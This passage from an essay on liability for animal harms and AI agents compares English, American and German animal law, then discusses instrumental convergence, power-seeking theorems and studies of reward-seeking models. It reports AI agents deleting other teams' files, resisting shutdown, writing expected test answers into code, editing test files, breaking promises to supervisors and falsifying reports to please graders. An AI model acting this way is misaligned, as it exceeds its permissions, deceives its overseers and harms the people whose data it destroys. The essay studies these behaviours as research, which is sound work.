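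Requirement (b) is that the danger must be due to a characteristic that is not normal for the species, or one that is not normal "except at particular times or in particular circumstances". A dog that habitually attacked people carrying handbags met the first alternative. The standard examples of the second are a guard dog defending its territory and a cow with a young calf. Most cows are placid, but one that has just calved may charge at a walker with a dog.

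Under requirement (c), the keeper must have known about the characteristic. Courts have made this easier for victims to prove by accepting knowledge about the species. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a docile horse reared and fell on its seventeen-year-old rider. The horse's keepers were liable even though it had never reared before, because they were experienced with horses and knew that any horse might rear.

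### *Mirvahedy v Henley*

The House of Lords considered the second alternative in (b) in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home at night when a horse ran across the road and crashed into his car. It was one of three that the Henleys kept in a nearby field. Something had terrified the horses, but nobody found out what. They had pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one, galloped up a track, and run almost a mile along a minor road to the dual carriageway where the crash happened.

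The trial judge found that the Henleys had not been negligent, and Mirvahedy did not appeal against that finding. No one disputed requirements (a) and (c) in the House of Lords. The remaining question was whether the Henleys were strictly liable for horses that had behaved as any horse would if frightened badly enough.

The Court of Appeal had already read requirement (b) in two ways. The readings are named after *Cummings v Granger* (1977) and *Breeden v Lampard* (1985), as a later case, *Bodey v Hall*, explains. Under the *Cummings* reading, the requirement is met if the species behaves dangerously only in special circumstances and those circumstances arose. The judges in *Breeden* did not think this was enough, because a keeper might know that some animals of the species behave badly in a given situation but have no reason to think that his is one of them. The Henleys would lose under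 the *Cummings* reading and win under the *Breeden* one.

They lost by three votes to two. Lord Hobhouse, in the majority, thought the Act started from the assumption that domestic animals are not normally dangerous. That assumption can be wrong because an individual animal is unlike the rest of its species, or because special circumstances make an ordinary animal dangerous. Horses, for example, do not normally panic and ignore obstacles, but they do when very badly frightened.

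Lord Nicholls reached the same result but conceded a problem with it. Behaviour that is unusual for the species in the circumstances meets the first alternative, and behaviour that is usual in those circumstances will probably meet the second. The trial judge had complained that the requirement seemed to exclude nothing, because every time and every circumstance is "particular" in some way.

Nicholls answered with the example of a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury is likely to be severe because cows are heavy, so the cow meets requirement (a). But cows are always heavy, so their weight is neither abnormal for the species nor limited to particular occasions, and the keeper is not strictly liable. The Henleys' horse was heavy too, but Nicholls agreed with the Court of Appeal that the accident had happened because it was panicking.

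Nicholls did not claim that this was the better policy. People who keep an animal they know is dangerous in some circumstances could reasonably bear the loss when those circumstances arise. It would also be reasonable for everyone to accept the ordinary risks of common animals, as long as nobody has been careless. Nicholls thought Parliament had already chosen between these arguments, and judges only had to interpret the law it had passed.

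Lord Scott, who dissented with Lord Slynn, wanted strict liability only for abnormal characteristics that the keeper knew his animal had. He would have left normal behaviour to the law of negligence. He also objected that, under requirement (c), a keeper who doesn't know that horses bolt may escape liability, while a professional who does know is liable.

Mulheron's account of the Act's history gives Scott some support. The Law Commission, whose 1967 report led to the Act, compared knowingly keeping a savage Alsatian with keeping a tiger, and wanted strict liability for domestic animals to cover only attacks, which would exclude a bolting horse. But Parliament substantially changed the wording of the Commission's bill, so the Commission's intentions do not settle what the Act means.

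#### After *Mirvahedy*

Judges have since found some limits to the second alternative. In *Turnbull v Warrener* (2012), a horse wearing an unfamiliar bitless bridle galloped out of control and threw its rider. According to the bridle's manual, it made fewer than 1% of horses exuberant. Two of the three judges doubted that something so rare could count as a characteristic, while the third thought the horse had behaved normally for one with new equipment. In another case, a police dog bit an officer instead of a suspect. One judge thought the relevant characteristic was the breed's ability to respond to training. German shepherds have that ability all the time, so, like the cow's weight, it was not a basis for strict liability.

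The limit matters most in the High Court of Justice's *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022). Early one December morning, a taxi hit a mare on a main road in Surrey, and an eighteen-year-old passenger suffered a severe brain injury. The passenger's lawyers had to show that the mare was panicking. After four days of evidence and argument, the judge concluded from a straight line of damage along the taxi that the mare had been standing almost still. She found that the mare had wandered calmly out of her field and was probably tired.

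The owner of the horse in Schoultz's case was not liable, because the danger came from a large animal standing in the road, and horses are always large. Schoultz and Mirvahedy were both in vehicles that collided with loose horses, and neither had done anything wrong, but only Mirvahedy could recover from the owner under section 2(2), because only the horse in his case was frightened. English judges can find it hard to establish whether a horse was frightened, much as the rabbis had trouble finding out whether a lion had killed its prey to eat or to store, and the outcome of an expensive trial may depend on the answer.

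Attempts to change the Act have failed. An MP who introduced a bill in 2008 said that *Mirvahedy* had upset the balance between keepers and the public (Hansard, 2008), and the government consulted on a reform the following year. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 256* (2025), which reports on a rider's unsuccessful claim after a fall, notes that judges and academics have been criticising section 2 for fifty years.

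Some of this criticism concerns who can best control the risk. *The House of Lords and the Animals Act* (2003) suggests that strict liability seems fair when keepers can control the risk much better than potential victims can, for example because the animals are exotic and the public knows little about them. This is a good argument for holding a tiger's keeper strictly liable, but a weaker one for a horse's keeper, at least where drivers and walkers know roughly what to expect from horses.

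### American law

The Restatement (Third) of Torts is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, though it does not bind them. Sections 21 to 23 cover strict liability for animals.

Section 22 makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. An animal counts as wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. As in England, the classification depends on the category, so a hand-reared tiger is still a wild animal.

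Section 23 makes an owner strictly liable for harm that results from his animal's dangerous tendency if the tendency is abnormal for the animal's category and he knows, or has reason to know, of it. This is close to the rule that Lord Scott wanted for England. A horse that bolts when terrified does not have an abnormal tendency, so someone in Mirvahedy's position would normally have to prove negligence. On knowledge, the American rule is stricter than the English one, which requires the owner to have actually known of the tendency. An American owner who ignores obvious signs that his dog is dangerous can be strictly liable even if he never concluded that it was.

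Under section 21, the owner of livestock that intrude on someone else's land is strictly liable for the physical harm they do there. The rule excludes dogs and cats. It applies whether or not the animals were behaving normally, and they usually are, since cattle tend to walk through gaps in fences. If a panicked horse flattened a neighbour's greenhouse on its way to the road, its owner would be strictly liable for the greenhouse but not for the car.

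Section 21 imposes liability for ordinary behaviour, while section 23 requires abnormal behaviour. They differ because they cover different types of damage. Everyone knows that livestock stray and damage crops, and the neighbour has not agreed to have them there. Many states also have dog-bite statutes that make the owner liable without proof that he knew the dog was dangerous.

### German law

The first sentence of section 833 of the German Civil Code requires an animal's keeper to pay for the resulting harm if the animal kills or injures a person or damages a thing. Universität Potsdam's notes on the section define a keeper as someone who possesses the animal in his own interest, whether or not he owns it.

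The courts also require, though the Code does not, that the harm result from a danger specific to animals. The Bundesgerichtshof (2018), Germany's highest civil court, defines this danger as unpredictable and independent behaviour in keeping with animal nature, and accepts that it may be one cause among several. The Potsdam notes explain that many animals are very strong or have natural weapons, and that people cannot predict what they will do. The examples are a dog that bites, a horse that kicks and a bull that gores. Rav Huna thought goring was out of character for an ordinary ox, but German law treats it as typical animal behaviour.

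This removes most of the argument about normal and abnormal behaviour. A kick can be natural for a horse and still surprise everyone. The keeper is liable whether or not this horse had kicked before, and whether or not other horses would have done the same.

It does matter whether the animal acted by itself. Juraexamen.info, a website for law students, explains that an animal under human direction is only a tool, so any harm it does then involves no specific animal danger. If a rider deliberately steers a horse into someone, the victim has to rely on the ordinary rules about the rider's own conduct. By analogy, an AI agent that wiped a drive because its user told it to would be a tool, whereas one that wiped a folder unrelated to its task would be acting by itself.

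German law also treats a horse getting onto a road as a typical animal danger. The Bundesgerichtshof (2017) did so when a mare escaped from her pasture and caused an accident, and it did not need to establish whether she was frightened. Lowri's owner could therefore have been liable in Germany too.

#### Working animals

Under the second half of section 833, the keeper of a domestic animal that serves his profession, business or livelihood can avoid liability by proving that he supervised the animal with proper care, or that proper care would not have prevented the harm. The law therefore presumes that he was at fault unless he proves otherwise. The keeper of a pet, or of a horse ridden for pleasure, has no such defence.

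The mare's keeper worked full-time in a dairy and had four horses, which he said he kept for breeding. Two lower courts rejected the claim against him. According to a summary by DGUV, the German association for statutory accident insurance, the Bundesgerichtshof held that he was liable in principle under the general rule and sent the case back for a new decision.

Parliament added the exception in 1908. A century later, someone argued that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equality. DGUV (2009) reports that the Bundesgerichtshof upheld it, although the court accepted that the conditions behind the original decision had changed.

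German courts also use the idea of normal animal danger when they consider the victim's own behaviour. LG Koblenz (2022), a regional court, refused to reduce the damages of a woman with forty years' riding experience after an accident on an outing. She knew the defendant's horse and had exposed herself only to the normal danger of animals. The court would have blamed her only if she had knowingly taken a greater risk.

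### The same horse in four legal systems

The table applies these rules to a horse that someone keeps for pleasure riding. The keeper has fenced the field properly, knows that horses bolt when frightened, and has never had any trouble with this horse. In the first two cases, the horse gets onto a public road and a car hits it. In the third, it kicks a passer-by who has not provoked it.

| Legal system | It bolts in panic | It wanders out calmly | It kicks without provocation |
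|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, *actio de pauperie* | Not liable, if the keeper proves that fear explains it | Probably not liable, since there was no vice | Liable |
| England, Animals Act 1971 | Liable | Not liable | Not liable, unless horses are known to kick in such circumstances |
| United States, Restatement | Not strictly liable | Not strictly liable | Not strictly liable, without reason to know of an abnormal tendency |
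| Germany, section 833 | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Whenever the keeper is not liable under these rules, the victim could still sue for negligence, but would probably lose because the keeper was careful.

South African and English law reach opposite results when a horse panics, though both start from the fact that the horse did what frightened horses do. South African law excuses the owner because an animal that acts out of fear has done nothing wrong. English law holds him liable because he knew how frightened horses behave and still kept one.

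Classifying an AI agent's behaviour as abnormal is therefore not enough to decide who should be liable for it. Suppose agents of one make delete other people's files whenever a disk is almost full. This is normal for that make in those circumstances, but it is still misbehaviour by the standard of a well-behaved agent. An English court applying *Mirvahedy* by analogy would consider whether the user knew about it. Under section 23 of the Restatement, liability would depend on whether the relevant category was this make, for which the deletions are normal, or AI agents in general, for which they might not be.

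The American rules on dangerous tendencies, like the English ones, require a known risk, but the American rules also require the risk to be unusual. The owner of a normal horse exposes other people only to dangers that they also accept from everyone else's horses. Someone who keeps a tiger, or a horse that he knows attacks people, adds a further danger. English law after *Mirvahedy* also makes owners liable for some ordinary dangers, provided that these arise only occasionally.

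German law holds keepers liable because they chose to keep an animal. Nobody can be sure what an animal will do, so a person who keeps one for his own purposes pays for the harm it does, whether its behaviour was natural or strange. Judge Wallis gives the same reason in South Africa, but German courts do not let fear excuse the keeper. The exception for working animals is harder to explain this way. A horse breeder also chooses to keep horses, and makes money from them, but unlike a pleasure rider he can escape liability by proving that he was careful.

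## Harm from goal pursuit

According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The harm an AI agent will do in pursuing its goals may therefore be easier to predict than the wide variety of goals people give agents would suggest.

### Instrumental convergence

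The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case that AI systems could cause harm by pursuing their goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games while switched off, so if it can work this out, it has a reason to resist being switched off, even though nobody programmed it to. More computing power would help it win, so it also has a reason to break into other machines. Omohundro thought that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design would tend to improve and protect themselves, preserve their goals and gather resources, unless their designers took care to counteract these tendencies.

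The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the thesis more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list of these goals resembles Omohundro's and adds better technology. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If both claims are true, a harmless final goal gives little assurance that a very capable agent would pursue it harmlessly.

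The agent told to cut storage costs is a modest example. Deletion rights on another team's drive would help it, as they would help an agent told to find duplicate files or speed up the nightly backups, though none of these tasks involves the other team. But the thesis only covers what an agent has reason to do. A real agent might not notice that the rights would be useful, or might notice and not try to get them.

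### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward that depends on the state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the agent as much reward as possible over time. An agent's *power* in a given state is roughly the average reward it could get from there if its goal were picked at random.

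Suppose an agent can let people shut it down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then choose between outcomes B, C and D. The four outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to it, in one of 24 possible orders. In six of these orders, A is worth 4, so shutting down is optimal. In the other 18, the best outcome is B, C or D, so staying on is optimal. By staying on, the agent can get 4 in those 18 cases and 3 in the other six, an average of 3.75, compared with an average of 2.5 if it shuts down.

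Staying on is better in more of the 24 orders because it leaves three outcomes available, while shutting down leaves only one. If staying on led only to B, each choice would be better in 12 orders.

The general theorems compare two actions. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of all the options after the other, with the same structure but different states. Turner and colleagues proved that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the action with more options as favour the action with fewer. In many environments, this means that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

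The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and optimal behaviour. They also give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose goals deliberately. For example, a developer who rewarded the agent for stopping when asked, making A worth 4, would have picked one of the six orders in which shutdown is optimal. Trained systems are also not optimal, and they may not be trying to get reward at all, since training can reinforce habits that earned reward without making reward the system's goal.

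Power in this sense doesn't have to hurt anyone. For example, an agent that keeps some of its own disk space free has more options but takes nothing from other people. To conclude that power leads to harm, we need a further assumption, such as that resources are scarce or that people will try to stop the agent.

### Objections from Gallow and Sharadin

J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow found that a rational agent with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its own desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. Gallow found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that these results at best weakly support the prediction that superintelligence would be catastrophic.

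The bias towards having more choices might lead the storage agent to seek deletion rights, but not to use them on the backups, because an agent with random desires is as likely to want the backups kept as deleted. But real agents do not have random desires. Firms set them tasks in which money, access and computing power usually help. How far their instrumental goals converge therefore depends a great deal on those tasks, and we can't determine it by reasoning about rational agents in general.

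Nathaniel Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that the argument needs an account of what it means for an action to *promote* a goal. He argues that accounts based on probability and accounts based on how well an action fits a goal both undermine the frightening conclusions. The storage agent example partly shows why the definition matters, because whether deleting the backups promotes the goal of a lower bill depends on the alternative used for comparison. Deleting them makes a lower bill more likely than doing nothing would, but it may make one less likely than compressing old logs would, since the other team will probably complain and restore its files.

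Both objections apply to the strong conclusion that superintelligent agents would be dangerous whatever they wanted. Harm from goal pursuit can occur even if that conclusion is false, because it only requires that a particular agent find a particular harm useful for its task.

### Fourie's argument that instrumental goals are not faults

Researchers often treat instrumental goals as nearly inevitable while also trying to get rid of them. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, tries to resolve this tension by working out what sort of thing an instrumental goal is.

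#### AI systems have imposed ends

Aristotle held that natural things contain the source of their own characteristic changes. An acorn grows into an oak because of what it is. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, but its purpose as a bed comes from the people who make and use it. Fourie likens AI systems to the bed because their ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment. People may also impose different ends at different levels, so that the training objective conflicts with what a firm or a user later wants.

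People can tell an agent what goal to pursue, but training doesn't always give it the goal its developers intended. In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead. Developers can also reward the wrong thing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. If a firm rewarded an agent for free disk space, the agent might keep deleting files even when storage cost nothing.

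An AI system may therefore pursue a goal that nobody chose. Fourie can accept this, because the next step in the argument requires only that the system have some goal that came from outside it.

#### Some means are necessary for those ends

Aristotle called something *hypothetically necessary* if a given end requires it. Wood has no tendency of its own to be flat, but a bed needs a roughly level surface. Fourie applies this idea to AI. If training rewards long-term planning and a system operates where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary for the system, even though no designer asked for this. Fourie says this "is not a malfunction".

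Most instrumental goals are useful rather than necessary. The storage agent needed to free some space but could have compressed old logs, and a bed needs a level surface but not stolen timber. To establish that harmful instrumental goals are a robust tendency, Fourie would have to show that the harmful means is often the only one available, or at least the easiest. Gallow and Sharadin dispute claims of this kind, and Fourie cites both without answering them.

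#### Others arise by accident

Fourie thinks other instrumental goals arise by chance. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market and happens to meet someone who owes him money. The debtor pays him, though neither went there for that purpose. Similarly, a system's training, a user's request and a quirk of the infrastructure might combine to produce behaviour that nobody anticipated.

It seems wrong to call every such result a goal, since the man did not go to the market to collect a debt. If a server error gave the storage agent extra deletion rights, they would be useful to it, but it would not have pursued them. Any damage that followed might be a side-effect harm or an abnormal harm. An accident can still give a system a goal that it pursues. The coin was always on the right by an accident of the game's design, but afterwards the agent consistently ran to the right. Fourie's account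 would be clearer if it separated goals that arise by accident from useful results that neither the system nor anyone else was pursuing.

#### People should manage them

Fourie concludes that developers cannot remove instrumental goals as they would a software bug, and should instead choose ends, constraints and environments that keep the resulting behaviour acceptable. One suggestion is to make systems plan over shorter periods, which would make resource acquisition and self-preservation less necessary.

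This suggestion counts against Fourie's claim that instrumental goals cannot be removed. If an agent with a shorter planning period no longer needs extra resources, its developers have removed that instrumental goal. The claim holds only while the final goal, the planning period and the environment stay the same. Even if instrumental goals are inevitable, some may still be faults, just as bugs are faults even though every large program has them.

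The argument does give a good reason not to rely on patches. If the firm takes away the agent's access to the backup drive, the agent still has as much reason to free space, and may delete the old contracts instead. To change that, the firm has to change the task or reward the agent for leaving other people's files alone.

### Goal pursuit as normal operation

If Fourie is right, an agent that deletes backups to save money may be operating as its design leads it to. The agent that slows down a shared database is also operating normally. We can therefore distinguish goal-pursuit harm from side-effect harm only by asking whether the harm was useful to the system, not whether the system was working as usual.

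The three sources can also overlap, since a deletion that follows from an agent's design can still be abnormal compared with its own clean record. Someone who needs one label per harm could first check whether the harm served the goal, and use "abnormal" only if it did not. But this would group an agent's first deletion of a colleague's files with its fiftieth, although only the first should have been surprising. It is more informative to record both whether the harm served the goal and whether the behaviour was normal. For example, an ox that eats crops is both feeding itself and behaving normally. Normal behaviour can still be unacceptable, and Fourie says explicitly that managing instrumental goals does not mean accepting the harm.

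### Measuring whether models pursue reward

So far I have assumed that AI systems have goals that organise their behaviour.

Current models act as if they wanted high scores. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes models that write the expected test answers directly into their code, train on the test set or play down problems, though it calls this behaviour still somewhat incoherent. It is hard to tell from such behaviour what a model is aiming at, because a model that wants to please whatever is scoring it will act identically to one that wants to do what its developers intended, as long as the scoring rewards what they intended.

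*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. It concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

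The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact Python syntax for building lists, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. If each copy tended to use the style it had learned the grader rewards, that counted as the model favouring the grader's preferences over users'.

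The documents had to mention users as well as the grader, because otherwise a model might infer that users wanted whatever the grader rewarded and adopt the style for the users' sake. The documents also never described AI models acting on these preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. For the model trained to please graders, the two copies differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used comprehensions when the documents gave the grader and users conflicting preferences. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training.

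They then tested four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law as training went on. Its preferences among those three changed much less.

#### Broken promises and false reports

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also made honesty conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its work only by using it. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

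| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table even before it read any of the documents, so learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty had little effect on it. But learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. The early model became much more honest after reading either set of documents.

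In a second test, the model would suffer negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Again, beliefs about the grader made a small difference early in training and a large one later. The false report is the clearer case of goal-pursuit harm, because avoiding the consequences required false numbers. The coding task required editing a file, and an edit made with the supervisor's permission would have worked just as well.

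Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by changing the test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking more readily than Kimi K2.5.

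#### Goals, prompts and roles

Both copies of the late model received the same task, with no information about what the grader wanted, so following the prompt does not explain the difference between 87% and 9%. Højmark and colleagues kept the grader's preferences out of the prompt because models can recognise their inclusion as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and chose the users' preferred style.

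Role-play is harder to exclude. The model may have learned to play the part of an AI that tries to please its grader. This may not matter much for sorting harms, since a goal here is only the result that a system's steps work towards, and a model playing this part works towards the grader's approval. It matters more for predicting what the model will do in other settings, where it might drop the role. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and most of their tests were short programming tasks.

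There is also some evidence from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal representations differ between environments that are easy to cheat in and those that are not. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This suggests that the representation affected the model's behaviour even when its written reasoning did not mention the grader.

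None of these tests can show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen, one of the study's co-authors, doubts that today's incidents come from models with coherent long-term plans, but warns that a model with such a plan could look just like one that was cheating on a test.

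The o3 results come from a single training run and depend on the assumption that the documents changed only the model's beliefs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warned that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

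### How training spreads a trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures responsible. Most arguments about these pressures are qualitative, and the authors want measurements for comparing and testing those arguments. They also think identifying the pressures behind a bad trait is crucial for tackling its root cause. The framework tracks how common a trait is, which is not enough to establish that the trait is a goal.

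*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related tool, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If each possible answer has a fixed trait score *s*, the average score changes in one training step by

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where *ω* is the factor by which the step multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the grader and have a score of 1, while the rest have a score of 0. If a training step makes the flattering answers 1.5 times as likely, their share rises to 30%. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which matches the increase.

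The equation gives the same result whether flattery earned the reward or only tended to accompany good answers. This difference is close to Fourie's distinction between necessary and accidental instrumental goals. In the paper's toy model, reward can develop identically in several settings while the trait develops differently. Developers could try to find out whether flattery itself earned the reward by rewarding equally good answers without it and seeing whether it continued to spread.

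Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to spread because working out what the grader wants helps with almost every kind of task, while a trick for one kind is useless in others. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy model and finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, and that enough variety lets it dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Each halving of the initial rate requires about the same proportional increase in variety. If large models behave in the same way, developers who broaden training to make their models more capable will also make them more likely to pursue the grader's approval.

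## Harm as a side effect of normal operation

An AI agent can also do damage that is of no use to it, as the storage agent did when its scans slowed the shared database.

### Defining a side effect

A side effect is a result of a system's normal operation that does not serve its goal, whether or not the system predicted it. A harmful means, such as deleting backups to free space, does serve the goal, so it is not a side effect. Nor is a harm that the system was deployed to cause. Chocron and colleagues describe romance-scam agents that talk to hundreds of victims. These agents are working normally when they cheat people, but the victims' losses are the reason the operator deployed them.

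The test is still whether the system would have had less reason to act if the act did no harm. The scam agent would have had no reason to talk to people who would never pay. Asking whether the system would still have acted can give the wrong answer when an act has several benefits. Suppose an agent trying to outsell a rival collects prices from the rival's website so aggressively that the site goes down. The agent might have collected the prices even if the site had stayed up, but the outage also helped it outsell the rival, so the outage is a goal-pursuit harm.

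Whether an event counts as a harm depends on what it is compared with. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) say that an event harms someone if it causes their utility to fall below a default level. In one of their examples, a self-driving car steers into the safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver. He would have been injured much more severely if the car had done nothing, but he says he could have swerved safely if it had alerted him. On their account, people who disagree about whether the car harmed him may be disagreeing about which default to use. If it did harm him, the injury was a side effect, since the car would have had the same reason to steer into the fence if doing so hurt nobody.

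### Formal definitions of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, reverse the test by holding an outcome fixed instead of removing it. They ask whether the agent could then do just as well by acting differently. If it could, the agent was acting to bring that outcome about.

Suppose a lower bill is worth 10 to the storage agent. It can lower the bill by deleting the backups or by scanning the disks for duplicate files that nobody needs. Either option takes computing time worth 1, so its net value is 9. Doing nothing is worth 0.

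| Act | Outcome held fixed | Worth of doing nothing, with that outcome fixed | Worth of the act | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | Backups gone | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Scan the disks | Database slow | 0 | 9 | No |
| Scan the disks | Bill lower | 10 | 9 | Yes |

If the backups were going to vanish anyway, the agent would get its free space without deleting them, but it would still need to scan even if the database were going to be slow anyway.

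Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent with more than one reason to act intends the outcomes in a smallest set that would remove its reason to act if they were going to happen anyway. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, so planting the bomb is worth 100, leaving aside the risk of prison. The set contains both deaths, so he intends both. Testing each death separately would suggest that he intends neither, because if Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, and Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. If only Rufus's death were worth anything to Louis, the set would contain that death alone, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

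*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention and corrects some of its results. In one example, a recommender system tries to maximise viewing time. The best outcome for that goal is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but the system cannot make anyone fall asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the system intends this outcome. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

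Their definition covers what lawyers call direct intent but leaves out foreseen side effects. Under it, a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money does not intend to destroy his neighbour's car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it. The law can be stricter. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money has *indirect intent* to kill the passengers, because their deaths are almost certain. So even clearly showing that a harm was a side effect would not settle how a court should treat it.

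#### Testing for intention

Ward and colleagues also propose an experiment that does not require access to the system's beliefs. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. When a user told GPT-4 about a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it advised calling for emergency help and not self-treating. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4's first answer was meant to get the user to seek help. An engineer could test the storage agent similarly by slowing the database down beforehand. If the agent scanned anyway, the slowdown was probably not its reason for scanning.

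The experiment can mislead if the change gives the system other information. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, so the refusal need not mean that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Slowing the database could cause the same problem if the agent took it as a warning that other people were using the server.

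### Double effect and closeness

Moral philosophers have long used a similar distinction in the *doctrine of double effect*. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarise it, an act with good and bad effects is permissible if the agent intends the good effects, does not intend the bad ones as an end or a means, and the good outweighs the bad. The storage agent's scan meets the condition about intention, but it might fail the last one if it saves a few pounds on storage while other teams lose an afternoon's work.

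The doctrine is about whether an act is permissible, which is a separate question from who should pay for the damage. A firm might be right to run an urgent scan and still owe something to the people it inconvenienced.

The doctrine of double effect is hardest to apply when the means and the harm are very close together. In the standard trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one person. The death is a side effect because the diversion would have saved the five even if nobody had been on the side track. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. People usually judge this diversion less acceptable.

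Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found that their definition of intention gives different answers for the loop version of the trolley problem depending on which variables the model uses. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent intends to hit the person but not to kill them, since a collision the person survived would also have stopped the trolley. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death. They suggest using one variable when the agent cannot imagine hitting the person without killing them.

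The deleted backups raise the same difficulty. The agent needed to remove the files from the drive, but it did not need the other team to be without backups. The deletion would have freed just as much space if the team had kept another copy elsewhere. The harm is a means when described as "files removed from the drive", but it looks like a side effect when described as "the team lost its only backups".

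If the second description were enough, very little would count as a harmful means, because agents seldom gain from a victim's loss itself. It is better to apply the test to the damage than to the owner's resulting loss. The storage agent had to remove those files from that drive, so the deletion counts as goal pursuit, whether or not the agent knew about other copies. Which description to use is partly a matter of choice, and anyone who attaches legal consequences to the distinction should state that choice in advance. Otherwise each side in a dispute will pick the description that suits it.

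### Impact penalties

Side effects became a standard topic in AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which lists avoiding them as one of five practical research problems. Its example is a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The robot's reward depends only on the box, so it has no incentive to go around the vase. Designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they cannot list everything else the robot might break.

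An *impact penalty* instead charges the agent for changing the world, whatever the change is. The general formula is

*R*′ = *R* − *λd*,

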